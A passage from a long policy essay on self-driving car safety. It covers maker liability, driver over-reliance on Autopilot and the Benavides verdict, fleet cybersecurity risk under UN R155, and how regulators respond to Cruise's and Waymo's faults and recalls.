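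The industry could object that this punishes it for building safer cars. Suppose human drivers are in 100 injury crashes over some distance and cause 50 of them. A fleet with 82 percent fewer crashes would be in 18, so even if its maker had to pay for all of them, it would pay for far fewer than the 50 that human drivers cause. A fleet with only 20 percent fewer crashes would be in 80, and its maker could have to pay for more than 50. Awards against large companies may also be higher, and if they were nearly three times as high, the safer fleet's maker would no longer pay less than human drivers do. Limiting excessive awards would address that problem better than excusing every crash that a person would also have had.

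### Residual risk and dangerous products

Engineers define residual risk as the risk that remains after they have taken safety measures. A maker can call a danger residual only after looking for a remedy. A judge's separate opinion in *Self v. General Motors Corp*, another Californian case about a fuel tank, observed that no place on a car is safe for 20 gallons of petrol, and that this does not make every petrol car defective. Some risk of fire was residual as long as cars ran on petrol, but the Pinto's extra risk was not, because Ford could have removed much of it for $15.30.

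At some point, further safety is not worth the money. Viscusi cites Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer's example of a rule that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for 40 years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculates that a driver with the same priorities would pay an extra $48,077 for a car that was 5 percent safer. A maker that declines to spend at that rate is accepting a residual risk.

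Customers' choices can justify some additional risk. Ausness (2014) argues in *Danger Is My Business* that people should be able to buy cheaper, less safe products. That argument applies to a buyer who knowingly goes without an extra airbag. It is much weaker for a cheaper sensor that fails to detect cyclists, because the cyclists neither chose the car nor saved money on it.

A residual risk can also become a defect as the technology improves. Ford would have had to fit new parts to every Pinto, but a self-driving car's maker can often update its whole fleet's software for little more than the cost of developing and testing the change. If the maker has a tested update that would prevent deaths and decides not to send it, the unchanged car becomes a dangerous product.

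## How should intentional misuse count?

A maker's design choices also affect how easily people can misuse its cars. Some forms of misuse cause crashes often enough for a company to count them, while others may never happen, or may kill a hundred people in one day. This table orders the forms of misuse by how much harm the person intends.

| Misuse | What the person intends | How much of the harm a crash rate includes |
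|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on driver assistance | No harm | Most of it, while drivers' habits stay the same |
| Tricking the checks on a driver's attention | No harm, but a deliberate breach of the rules | Most of it, though the record may show only inattention |
| Pranks and vandalism | Annoyance, or damage to the car | Some of it |
| Using a car to commit a crime | Harm to others, with a car that works normally | Almost none, because the car need not crash |
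| Attacking one car or a whole fleet | Harm through the car's own controls | None until it happens |

Cases of over-reliance, though not intentional misuse, have given American regulators and courts their main opportunity to decide when a maker is responsible for what its customers do.

### Drivers who trust Autopilot too much

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died.

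For 109 crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In a group of 135 incidents, 82 percent of the drivers braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. Drivers were crashing even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

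NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that put few limits on its use. Autopilot's steering switched off when a driver corrected it, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In the competing systems NHTSA tested, steering resumed automatically after a correction. The name "Autopilot" also suggests a car that needs no driver, while other carmakers use words such as "assist".

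These findings do not show that Autopilot raises the crash rate. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags fire in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record, so nobody knows the true rate. Goodall's adjusted figures, which show about 10 percent fewer crashes with Autopilot on, could be right even though the system makes some drivers fatally inattentive. The total of 956 includes 165 crashes in which another vehicle was at fault and 81 that had nothing to do with Autopilot or happened when it was not fully on.

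In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, according to Quartz. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances, and updated the cars' software. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Crashes of updated cars and some preliminary tests led NHTSA to open a new inquiry into whether the update worked.

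### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system would have held the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. The impact pushed the Chevrolet into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

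The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but neither sounded a warning nor braked. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, and he could get it back after a brief stop. It had already locked him out once on the fatal trip.

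In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). McGee had settled earlier and was not a defendant. Tesla owed its third of the $129 million in compensation, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. People drop phones in every kind of car, and drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have crashed anyway. Judge Beth Bloom replied before the trial that a defect need only be a substantial cause of an injury, and that an injury can have several such causes. One expert had testified that switching off the automatic steering for a week after three lockouts would have prevented the crash. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal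 (2026) quotes Tesla's objection that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

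NetChoice, which joined the Chamber's brief, says the award applies today's standards to a 2019 car. That objection is weak when it comes to where Autopilot would work. The victims' lawyers pointed out that by 2019 Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on its intended roads, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. The objection is stronger for emergency braking, because Tesla said there was no evidence that any other car of the time would have stopped for the side of a parked vehicle.

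The jury's percentages determine who pays, but they do not mean that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes. A comparison with human drivers should count Benavides's death in full, regardless of who was to blame.

### When misuse becomes the maker's problem

American regulators have held makers responsible for some misuse since long before Autopilot. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect can include failures caused by owners' abuse, if the abuse is "reasonably foreseeable". NHTSA (2016) applies this standard to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin and tells makers to keep looking for such risks after selling the cars.

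Florida's law on defective products is similar because it covers any use that the maker could reasonably foresee, but it does not require that a product can never hurt anyone. Foreseeability alone cannot be enough, since any maker of kitchen knives can foresee a stabbing. The case against Tesla was stronger because its system had recorded McGee's misuse, its own surveys showed that many people thought Autopilot meant the car could drive itself, and at least one competitor already had a partial remedy.

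Drivers who deliberately trick the attention checks deserve more of the blame than drivers whose attention drifts. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that Tesla owners shared such tricks for years. Once a trick is common knowledge, the maker can foresee it and should make it harder if the cost is reasonable, although no maker can be expected to stop every determined owner. The same article describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Bystanders have not agreed to any of the driver's risks, so the maker has more reason to protect them.

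A driverless taxi avoids this problem because nobody has to supervise it. It can still attract vandals, as Uber's test cars did. Such vandalism is frequent enough for a company to count, and the company can compare it with vandalism of ordinary taxis.

Crimes that leave the car undamaged are harder to count. A driverless taxi will carry a burglar away from a house like any other passenger, whereas a human driver might become suspicious and call the police. A company can partly make up for this by checking passengers' identities and putting cameras in the cars, but honest passengers then lose some privacy. Since people can also use their own cars for burglary, it seems enough to require that a driverless taxi be no more useful to a criminal than a taxi with a human driver.

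### The Jeep recall and the rules that followed

In 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed they could wirelessly control a Jeep Cherokee on the road, including its brakes, leaving the driver helpless. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability* reports that the company called the recall voluntary and knew of no injuries, but Matthews's *Jeep Hack* (2015) cites a report that it had acted under government pressure.

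NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that a quarter of the recalled vehicles, about 358,000, still lacked the update nine months after the announcement. By July 2017, the company had repaired 98.6 percent. Makers can now send many updates wirelessly, which fixes security flaws much faster, but an attacker who took over the update system could reach the same cars just as quickly.

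Fiat Chrysler's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the weakness a safety defect even though nobody had been hurt. NHTSA's bulletin supports that view, saying that a software defect can exist before any failure if engineers know the cause of the hazard. ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies* quotes a stronger statement, apparently from the draft: "it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities". On this reasoning, a criminal attack can be foreseeable misuse, and the maker has to guard against it as it would against careless driving. After public comments, NHTSA left cybersecurity for later guidance but insisted that it still had authority over it.

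Countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) go further, because they check a maker's security before they approve its cars. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe.) The maker must:

- run a security management system that an authority has certified, for up to three years at a time
- assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including risks from suppliers, the company's own staff, its servers and its software updates
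- protect the vehicle with "proportionate" measures and test them before approval
- watch for attacks for as long as any vehicle of that type remains in use
- report to the authority at least once a year.

The authority must check the documents and test a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the maker has not met these requirements, and it may withdraw approval later. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new types of vehicle in Great Britain since June 2026. The regulation deals only with threats to a vehicle's electronics, not with crimes that people commit using an unaltered car.

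It also sets no limit on how likely a successful attack may be. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the same protection is proportionate, although they have to tell each other which methods and criteria they use.

### People already use cars as weapons

People have used human-driven vehicles to kill deliberately. In July 2016, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. On 1 January 2025, a man in a pickup truck killed 14 people in New Orleans. Neither attacker needed any technical skill. A fair comparison has to include such killings for both human-driven and self-driving cars, or leave them out for both.

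Ordinary cars can be hacked too. The Jeep was an ordinary car, and its driver could not stop the researchers. Automation therefore adds only part of the risk of a cyberattack, though software controls more of a self-driving car and there may be nobody inside who could intervene.

Self-driving cars would help in one respect, because a car designed to avoid hitting people is a poor weapon for someone who cannot alter it. But attackers can still use ordinary cars as long as those are easy to get, so a small driverless fleet adds a new method of attack without removing the old one. Suppose that attackers using vehicles kill 20 people a year in the United States. A fleet that drives 600 million miles a year does about 0.018 percent of American driving. Even if it prevented the same share of these killings, it would save only about 0.004 lives a year.

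Someone who drives into a crowd controls one vehicle and will probably be caught or killed, whereas an attacker who compromised a fleet might control hundreds of cars, possibly from another country. In the Nice attack, a single heavy vehicle killed nearly a hundred people, so a fleet attack with a similar toll is conceivable even if most of the cars hit nobody.

### Why a quiet past proves little

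Miles without an attack are weak evidence that a fleet is secure, because attackers choose when to attack. An ordinary software fault has some chance of appearing on every trip, so engineers are more likely to find it as the cars drive more. An attacker who discovers a weakness can keep it secret until the fleet is larger or a political crisis gives them a reason to use it. Because the cars share software, one weakness can cause crashes across the fleet, as an unintended fault can, but an attacker can also choose the time and place where the cars would do the most damage.

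Even without such planning, the evidence would build up slowly. Suppose a successful attack on a fleet has the same probability p every year, independently of earlier years. The chance of n quiet years is then

P(no attack in n years) = (1 − p)^n

Ten years without such an attack would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly probability above 26 percent. Showing that the probability is below 5 percent would take 59 years without one. Driving ten times as far each year would not reduce the number of years needed, because the calculation counts years, not miles. The probability also changes as attackers learn and defences improve, so even 59 years would not show that the current probability is below 5 percent.

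### How likely an attack would have to be

A more useful calculation asks how likely an attack would have to be to cancel the lives that the cars save. Take a fleet that drives 600 million miles a year and has 80 percent fewer deaths than the American rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. Human drivers would cause 6.6 deaths over that distance and the fleet causes 1.3, so it saves about 5.3 lives a year. The break-even point is

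yearly probability = lives saved per year / deaths in one attack

If an attack would kill 100 people, the fleet's safety advantage over human drivers would disappear at an attack probability of 5.3 / 100, or about 5 percent a year, which means one attack every 19 years on average. A lower probability would still reduce the advantage. At 1 percent a year, attacks would add one expected death annually, and the advantage would fall from 80 to 65 percent.

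The table gives the break-even point for other fleets with the same 80 percent reduction. For fleets that save more lives in a year than one attack would take, it instead gives the break-even point as a number of attacks per year.

| Miles per year | Lives saved per year | Attack kills 10 | Attack kills 100 | Attack kills 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million (Waymo's current pace) | 1.8 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
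| 600 million | 5.3 | 53% | 5.3% | 0.53% |
| 6 billion | 53 | 5 attacks | 53% | 5.3% |
| 33 billion (1% of American driving) | 290 | 29 attacks | 3 attacks | 29% |

A larger fleet saves more lives, so a higher risk of attack is acceptable, but only if the maker can stop the size of an attack from growing with the fleet. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive 60,000 miles a year, or 600 million miles in total, and an attack makes one car in every 100 kill someone. The attack would kill 100 people. With 100,000 cars, the fleet would save ten times as many lives, but the attack would also kill ten times as many people, so the break-even risk would stay at 5.3 percent. A larger fleet may also be a more tempting target, though its owner can afford better defences.

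These figures include only deaths. If the fleet matched Waymo's record on injuries, it would also prevent about 1,900 injury crashes a year. With those included, the benefit could outweigh a higher probability of attack. An attack would also injure people, but probably not that many every year.

### Adding, capping or inspecting

One approach is to **add attacks to the expected total**, so that a death counts the same whether a sensor error or a murderer causes it. This is the natural choice for anyone who wants to save the most lives, and it would work well if we knew the probability of an attack. For the fleet in the example, a yearly probability of 0.1 percent gives a net saving of 5.2 lives a year, while 10 percent gives a net loss of 4.7. Past attacks don't yet give us enough evidence to tell which estimate is right, so a maker could choose the one that suits it. The calculation is more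 reliable when used in reverse, to work out how secure the fleet has to be.

A second approach is to **cap the worst case** by limiting how many cars one attack can reach. For example, the maker could divide its 10,000 cars into ten groups with separate protection. If each group had a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that killed ten people, the expected loss would be one death a year, the same as with a 1 percent annual chance of one attack that killed 100. The cap would still help, because 100 deaths at once might overwhelm hospitals and would be more likely to provoke a backlash that keeps safer cars off the road for years. Setting the cap also does not require guessing what attackers want.

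The separation may fail, for instance if all ten groups share the weakness that the attacker has found. The cap is also hard to set. A cap of ten deaths would be stricter than anything society demands of lorries, even though an attacker used one to kill 86 people in Nice. Being stricter with a fleet is somewhat justified, because an attacker could use it in a hundred streets at once, which one lorry driver could not do.

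The UN regulation takes a third approach, in which authorities **judge the security measures**. They can do this before the first car goes on sale, and a maker cannot pass just because nobody has attacked its cars yet. But a company with poor security can still produce good paperwork, and attack methods may change before a three-year certificate expires. Outside researchers exposed the Jeep's weakness, which is a good argument for letting independent teams attack the cars under controlled conditions and measuring how quickly the company detects and stops them.

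Inspection and a cap work best together, and the break-even point indicates how strict they should be. If one attack on the fleet in the example could kill 100 people, independent testers should have good reason to think that its yearly probability is far below 5 percent. If it could kill 1,000, they would need to be confident that the probability is far below 0.5 percent, which is much harder to establish. Before expanding its fleet, a maker that cannot provide that assurance should reduce the number of cars a single attack could reach.

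## What should regulators do when a car with a good average record behaves dangerously?

A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still repeat one dangerous mistake. Regulators can let the cars drive while engineers fix the fault, keep them away from the places where it occurs, or stop the whole fleet. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but left them on city streets. A partial limit like this is usually the best choice, because stopping a fleet as safe as Waymo's would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. Stopping the whole fleet is easier to defend when regulators can no longer trust what the company tells them, which was the main problem with Cruise.

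### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, with her underneath. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had designed the car to pull over after such a collision. The woman survived with severe injuries.

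Cruise met officials from several agencies the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the company tried to play them the full video, but its staff did not mention that the car had moved off again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it saw only the part of the video up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information.

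Cruise then suspended all its driverless operations and recalled 950 cars for a software update. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is 0.01 to 0.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles for human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. A fleet with this fault could still have been safer than human drivers, and Cruise had an update ready within about five weeks. The dragging alone would hardly have justified a suspension longer than that. The missing information was a better reason for one, because regulators depended on Cruise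 for nearly everything else they knew about its cars.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo also designed its software to avoid blocking buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September and lists 12 citations by 14 November.

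Waymo sent corrected software to every car between 5 and 17 November. It believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. It could not order Waymo to stop, because Texas law bars local bodies from regulating driverless cars. NHTSA official Tanya Topka wrote to Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had agreed to the district's request (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

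Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on a recall in December. American school transport officials estimate, from a survey of bus drivers, that drivers do this about 40 million times a year, or roughly 12 times per million miles driven. Austin's schools had counted 24 violations by Waymo's cars by mid-January 2026 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo drove 21.1 million miles in Austin up to June 2026. Even if only a quarter of those miles fell in the four months of violations, its cars committed about 5 violations per million miles. The two counts come from very different methods, but Waymo's cars may well have illegally passed fewer buses than human drivers would have over the same distance.

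A human driver who passes a stopped school bus has usually failed to notice it or is in a hurry. Waymo's cars detected the bus, stopped, and then started moving again because of a rule that Waymo's engineers could change. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The comparison with human drivers therefore does little to excuse the delay in finding a fix that worked.

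The NTSB is examining the Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the repair. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

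None of the cases in Waymo's recall filing led to a collision. A Waymo did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, but no school bus was involved. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which is investigating that crash separately.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As in Uber's crash in Tempe, the sensors detected the danger but the software did not respond well enough. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where they were likely to meet floods on faster roads. The recall in May made this restriction official while engineers worked on a permanent repair. Passengers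 lost some trips in bad weather, but the rest of the service could continue.

The freeway problem was harder to contain. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo paused freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

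The repair did not work for long. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, another Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. It told KQED that the "recurring incursions" were an imminent hazard in places where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and said the California incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency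 vehicles and other hazards. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV has set no date for its return.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for the closed freeway lanes, and the other is for cars that did not respond properly to hand signals from police and other emergency workers. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

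| Recall | Cars | Dangerous behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus was still stopped | Finished before the recall, but most known incidents came later |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a permanent repair to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving into freeway construction zones | Finished by 29 June, but incidents resumed in October |
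| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | None yet, so the cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for hand signals | Finished on 6 November |

When ordinary cars are recalled, their owners are told to take them to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns the cars it recalls and can update all of them within days, so a recall mainly creates a public record of the fault and the promised repair. NHTSA can then check whether the repair does what Waymo promised, as it is now doing in the school bus case.

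### Who can limit or stop the cars

The United States divides these powers between federal and state governments. The federal regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars before they go on the road. States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate, and many set few conditions. The California DMV's freeway ban applied only in that state, and Waymo voluntarily kept its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well.

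| Power | United States | Great Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a car before use | No federal approval, but some states require permits | Ministers authorise each type of car | National authorities approve each type under EU rules | Ministries approve models, and cities license driverless services |
| Limiting where it drives | States, through permits or general rules | Ministers, with local consent for taxi services | Member states and local authorities | Cities, often road by road |
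| Collecting safety reports | NHTSA for crashes, and some states | Ministers, under the 2024 Act | The authority that approved the car | City and national authorities |
| Requiring repairs or stopping the cars | NHTSA through recalls, and states through permits | Ministers, who can suspend an authorisation | Authorities, which can require recalls or withdraw approval | The national market regulator through recalls, and cities through licences |

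Examiners can catch a fault before a car is approved for use, but only if they think to look for it. Britain, the EU and the new UN rules rely heavily on the safety case. A useful safety case for a freeway taxi would have to explain how the car recognises a lane that workers have closed with cones. If cars then drove between the cones, the regulator could identify which part of the safety case had failed and ask for new evidence before the cars returned to the road.

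Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information that the authorities need, so it would also have applied to Cruise's silence. The full system is not due to start until 2027. China also regulates the people who help the cars. Transport ministry guidance from 2023 requires at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. City licences let Chinese officials act quickly, but outsiders see much less of the evidence than they do in California.

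Under rules California adopted in April 2026, makers of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to carry the public (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Fifty thousand miles is far too short a distance to measure a crash rate. A car with twice the human rate of injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates would have a 69 percent chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

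California's rules are more useful once the cars are in service. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit if its cars do not comply. The power to restrict a permit matters because a regulator that can only suspend a whole fleet may hesitate to act on a smaller fault.

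Congress has been trying to pass a national law for self-driving cars since 2017, when the House passed a bill that the Senate never voted on. A House bill introduced in early 2026 would require makers to prepare a safety case and would override many state rules. But in November 2026, officials were still using recalls, crash reports and state permits to deal with Waymo.

National rules would close gaps between states. But if Congress had overridden state permits without giving NHTSA a similar power, nobody could have imposed California's freeway ban so quickly. NHTSA usually has to investigate a defect before it can force a recall. Its first school-bus investigation had been open for nearly eight weeks when Waymo filed its recall.

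### What regulators do not find out

NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order created the only national collection of crash data on driverless cars. Companies must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars have driven or whether a person was at the wheel for those miles. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

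Without mileage, regulators cannot tell whether a fleet is becoming more dangerous or only larger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 cars in the company's February 2024 recall, a tenth of the number in November 2026. If a company's fleet and its monthly crashes both grew tenfold, its cars might be as safe as before. If crashes grew only fivefold, the cars might be twice as safe, or each car might be driving half as much.

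The work is also slow. IIHS researchers had to sort the reports by hand, and their results, published in July 2026, only cover crashes through the end of 2024. More than four fifths of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026 came after 2024. In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some very minor damage, which makes the comparison with human drivers a little easier but does not provide the missing mileage data.

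Even perfect crash data would have missed most of the behaviour that led to Waymo's recalls, because a car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane usually hits nothing. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It knew of one incident and wanted to find out whether there were others (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)). Waymo had found a case through its own monitoring more than three weeks before the investigation opened.

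A better rule would require every company to report its driverless miles each month, by city and type of road. Each report would also cover a short list of dangerous events, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed road or blocking an emergency vehicle, whether or not they led to a crash. Companies already record most of this, so the extra cost should be small. Waymo publishes its mileage and is still the market leader, which weakens any objection that rivals could learn about a company's business from these figures.

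### What a month's suspension would cost

Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, or 16.7 million a month. If human drivers covered those miles for a month on the same streets, the crash rates in Waymo's comparison give these results:

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo's cars | Extra crashes from a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 63 | 11 | 52 |
| Airbag fired | 27 | 5 | 22 |
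| Serious injury or death | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

With the rates in the IIHS study, which leave out many minor injuries, the estimate falls from 52 extra injury crashes to about 30. Deaths are harder to estimate. If the death rate for Waymo's cars is 80 percent below the national rate, a suspension would lead to about one extra death every seven months.

These numbers assume that a human drives every suspended mile. Some passengers would take a bus, walk or stay at home, and some of the taxis' empty miles would disappear. If s is the share of miles that human drivers take over,

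extra injury crashes = 16.7 × (3.77 × s − 0.67)

The suspension causes 20 extra injury crashes if s is 50 percent. It prevents crashes overall only if s is below 18 percent, which is unlikely in American cities where most people travel by car. The estimate also depends on who drives. If all the replacement drivers were sober and attentive, and had a third fewer crashes than average, the original 52 would fall to about 31.

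The estimate leaves out the fault that led to the suspension if that fault is too new to have affected the crash record. It also leaves out how a suspension might change companies' later behaviour, since it might make all of them test their updates more carefully or report less. And because it counts only injuries, it omits the loss of a convenient way to travel for people who cannot drive.

A limit aimed at the fault gives up much less safety. Waymo drove roughly a million miles a month in Austin in 2025 and early 2026. If it had stopped for four hours on each school day, and its driving were spread evenly over the day, it would have driven about 110,000 fewer miles a month. At Austin's crash rates, having people drive those miles instead would have led to about 0.3 more injury crashes a month, or about one every three months.

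Austin's schools recorded about six violations a month. The pause would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if at least one in 20 of those violations would otherwise have injured someone. The real share is probably far lower, since none of the known violations injured anyone. This calculation supports Waymo's decision to keep driving, though a pause could still be reasonable for someone who gives more weight to a child's severe injury than to an adult's bruise. Routing the cars away from streets where buses were stopping might have given most of the protection while causing fewer injuries than the pause.

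### When a good average is not enough

Critics of suspensions can therefore point to real harm. On Waymo's figures, a fault would have to cause more than 52 injury crashes a month before stopping the whole fleet reduced the total number of injury crashes. Waymo's cars have only about 11 a month from all causes. If a fleet's average is as good as Waymo's, stopping all of it over a fault already reflected in its record would almost always lead to more injury crashes than it prevented.

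The argument is much weaker for the freeway ban. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so nobody outside the company knows whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. Passengers can also still take the same cars by a slower route on surface streets, where the cars' record is excellent, so only some will switch to a human driver to save time.

Those who defend such limits argue that a known fault should be fixed whatever the average. Every car with the same software can repeat the same mistake, so correcting it does more than retraining one bad driver. The fault can also endanger people outside the car, such as road workers, who gain little from the injuries that Waymo prevents at city intersections.

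The strongest argument for restricting the cars on one type of road or at one time of day is that it gives the company a reason to fix the fault quickly while keeping most of the safety benefit. If a good average excused every fault, the safest company would have the least reason to hurry. Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when a fault, such as a defective update, could occur anywhere and injure many people at once, or when the company has hidden what happened.

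Regulators should become stricter when a repair fails. Waymo returned to freeways within six weeks of the May incidents, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. A promise of better software was less credible the second time, so California was right to ask for proof before lifting the ban.

Proving that the repair works can be fairly simple. If repaired cars meet 300 stopped school buses and wait for all of them, this shows with 95 percent confidence that they pass fewer than 1 in 100. Showing that they pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo tested its software with Austin's school buses in December 2025, and another violation followed on 12 January, so a staged test with a few buses is not enough. The encounters need to vary in light, traffic and road layout. Waymo can simulate many of them and collect others on the road with a person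 at the wheel, as it is already doing on freeways.
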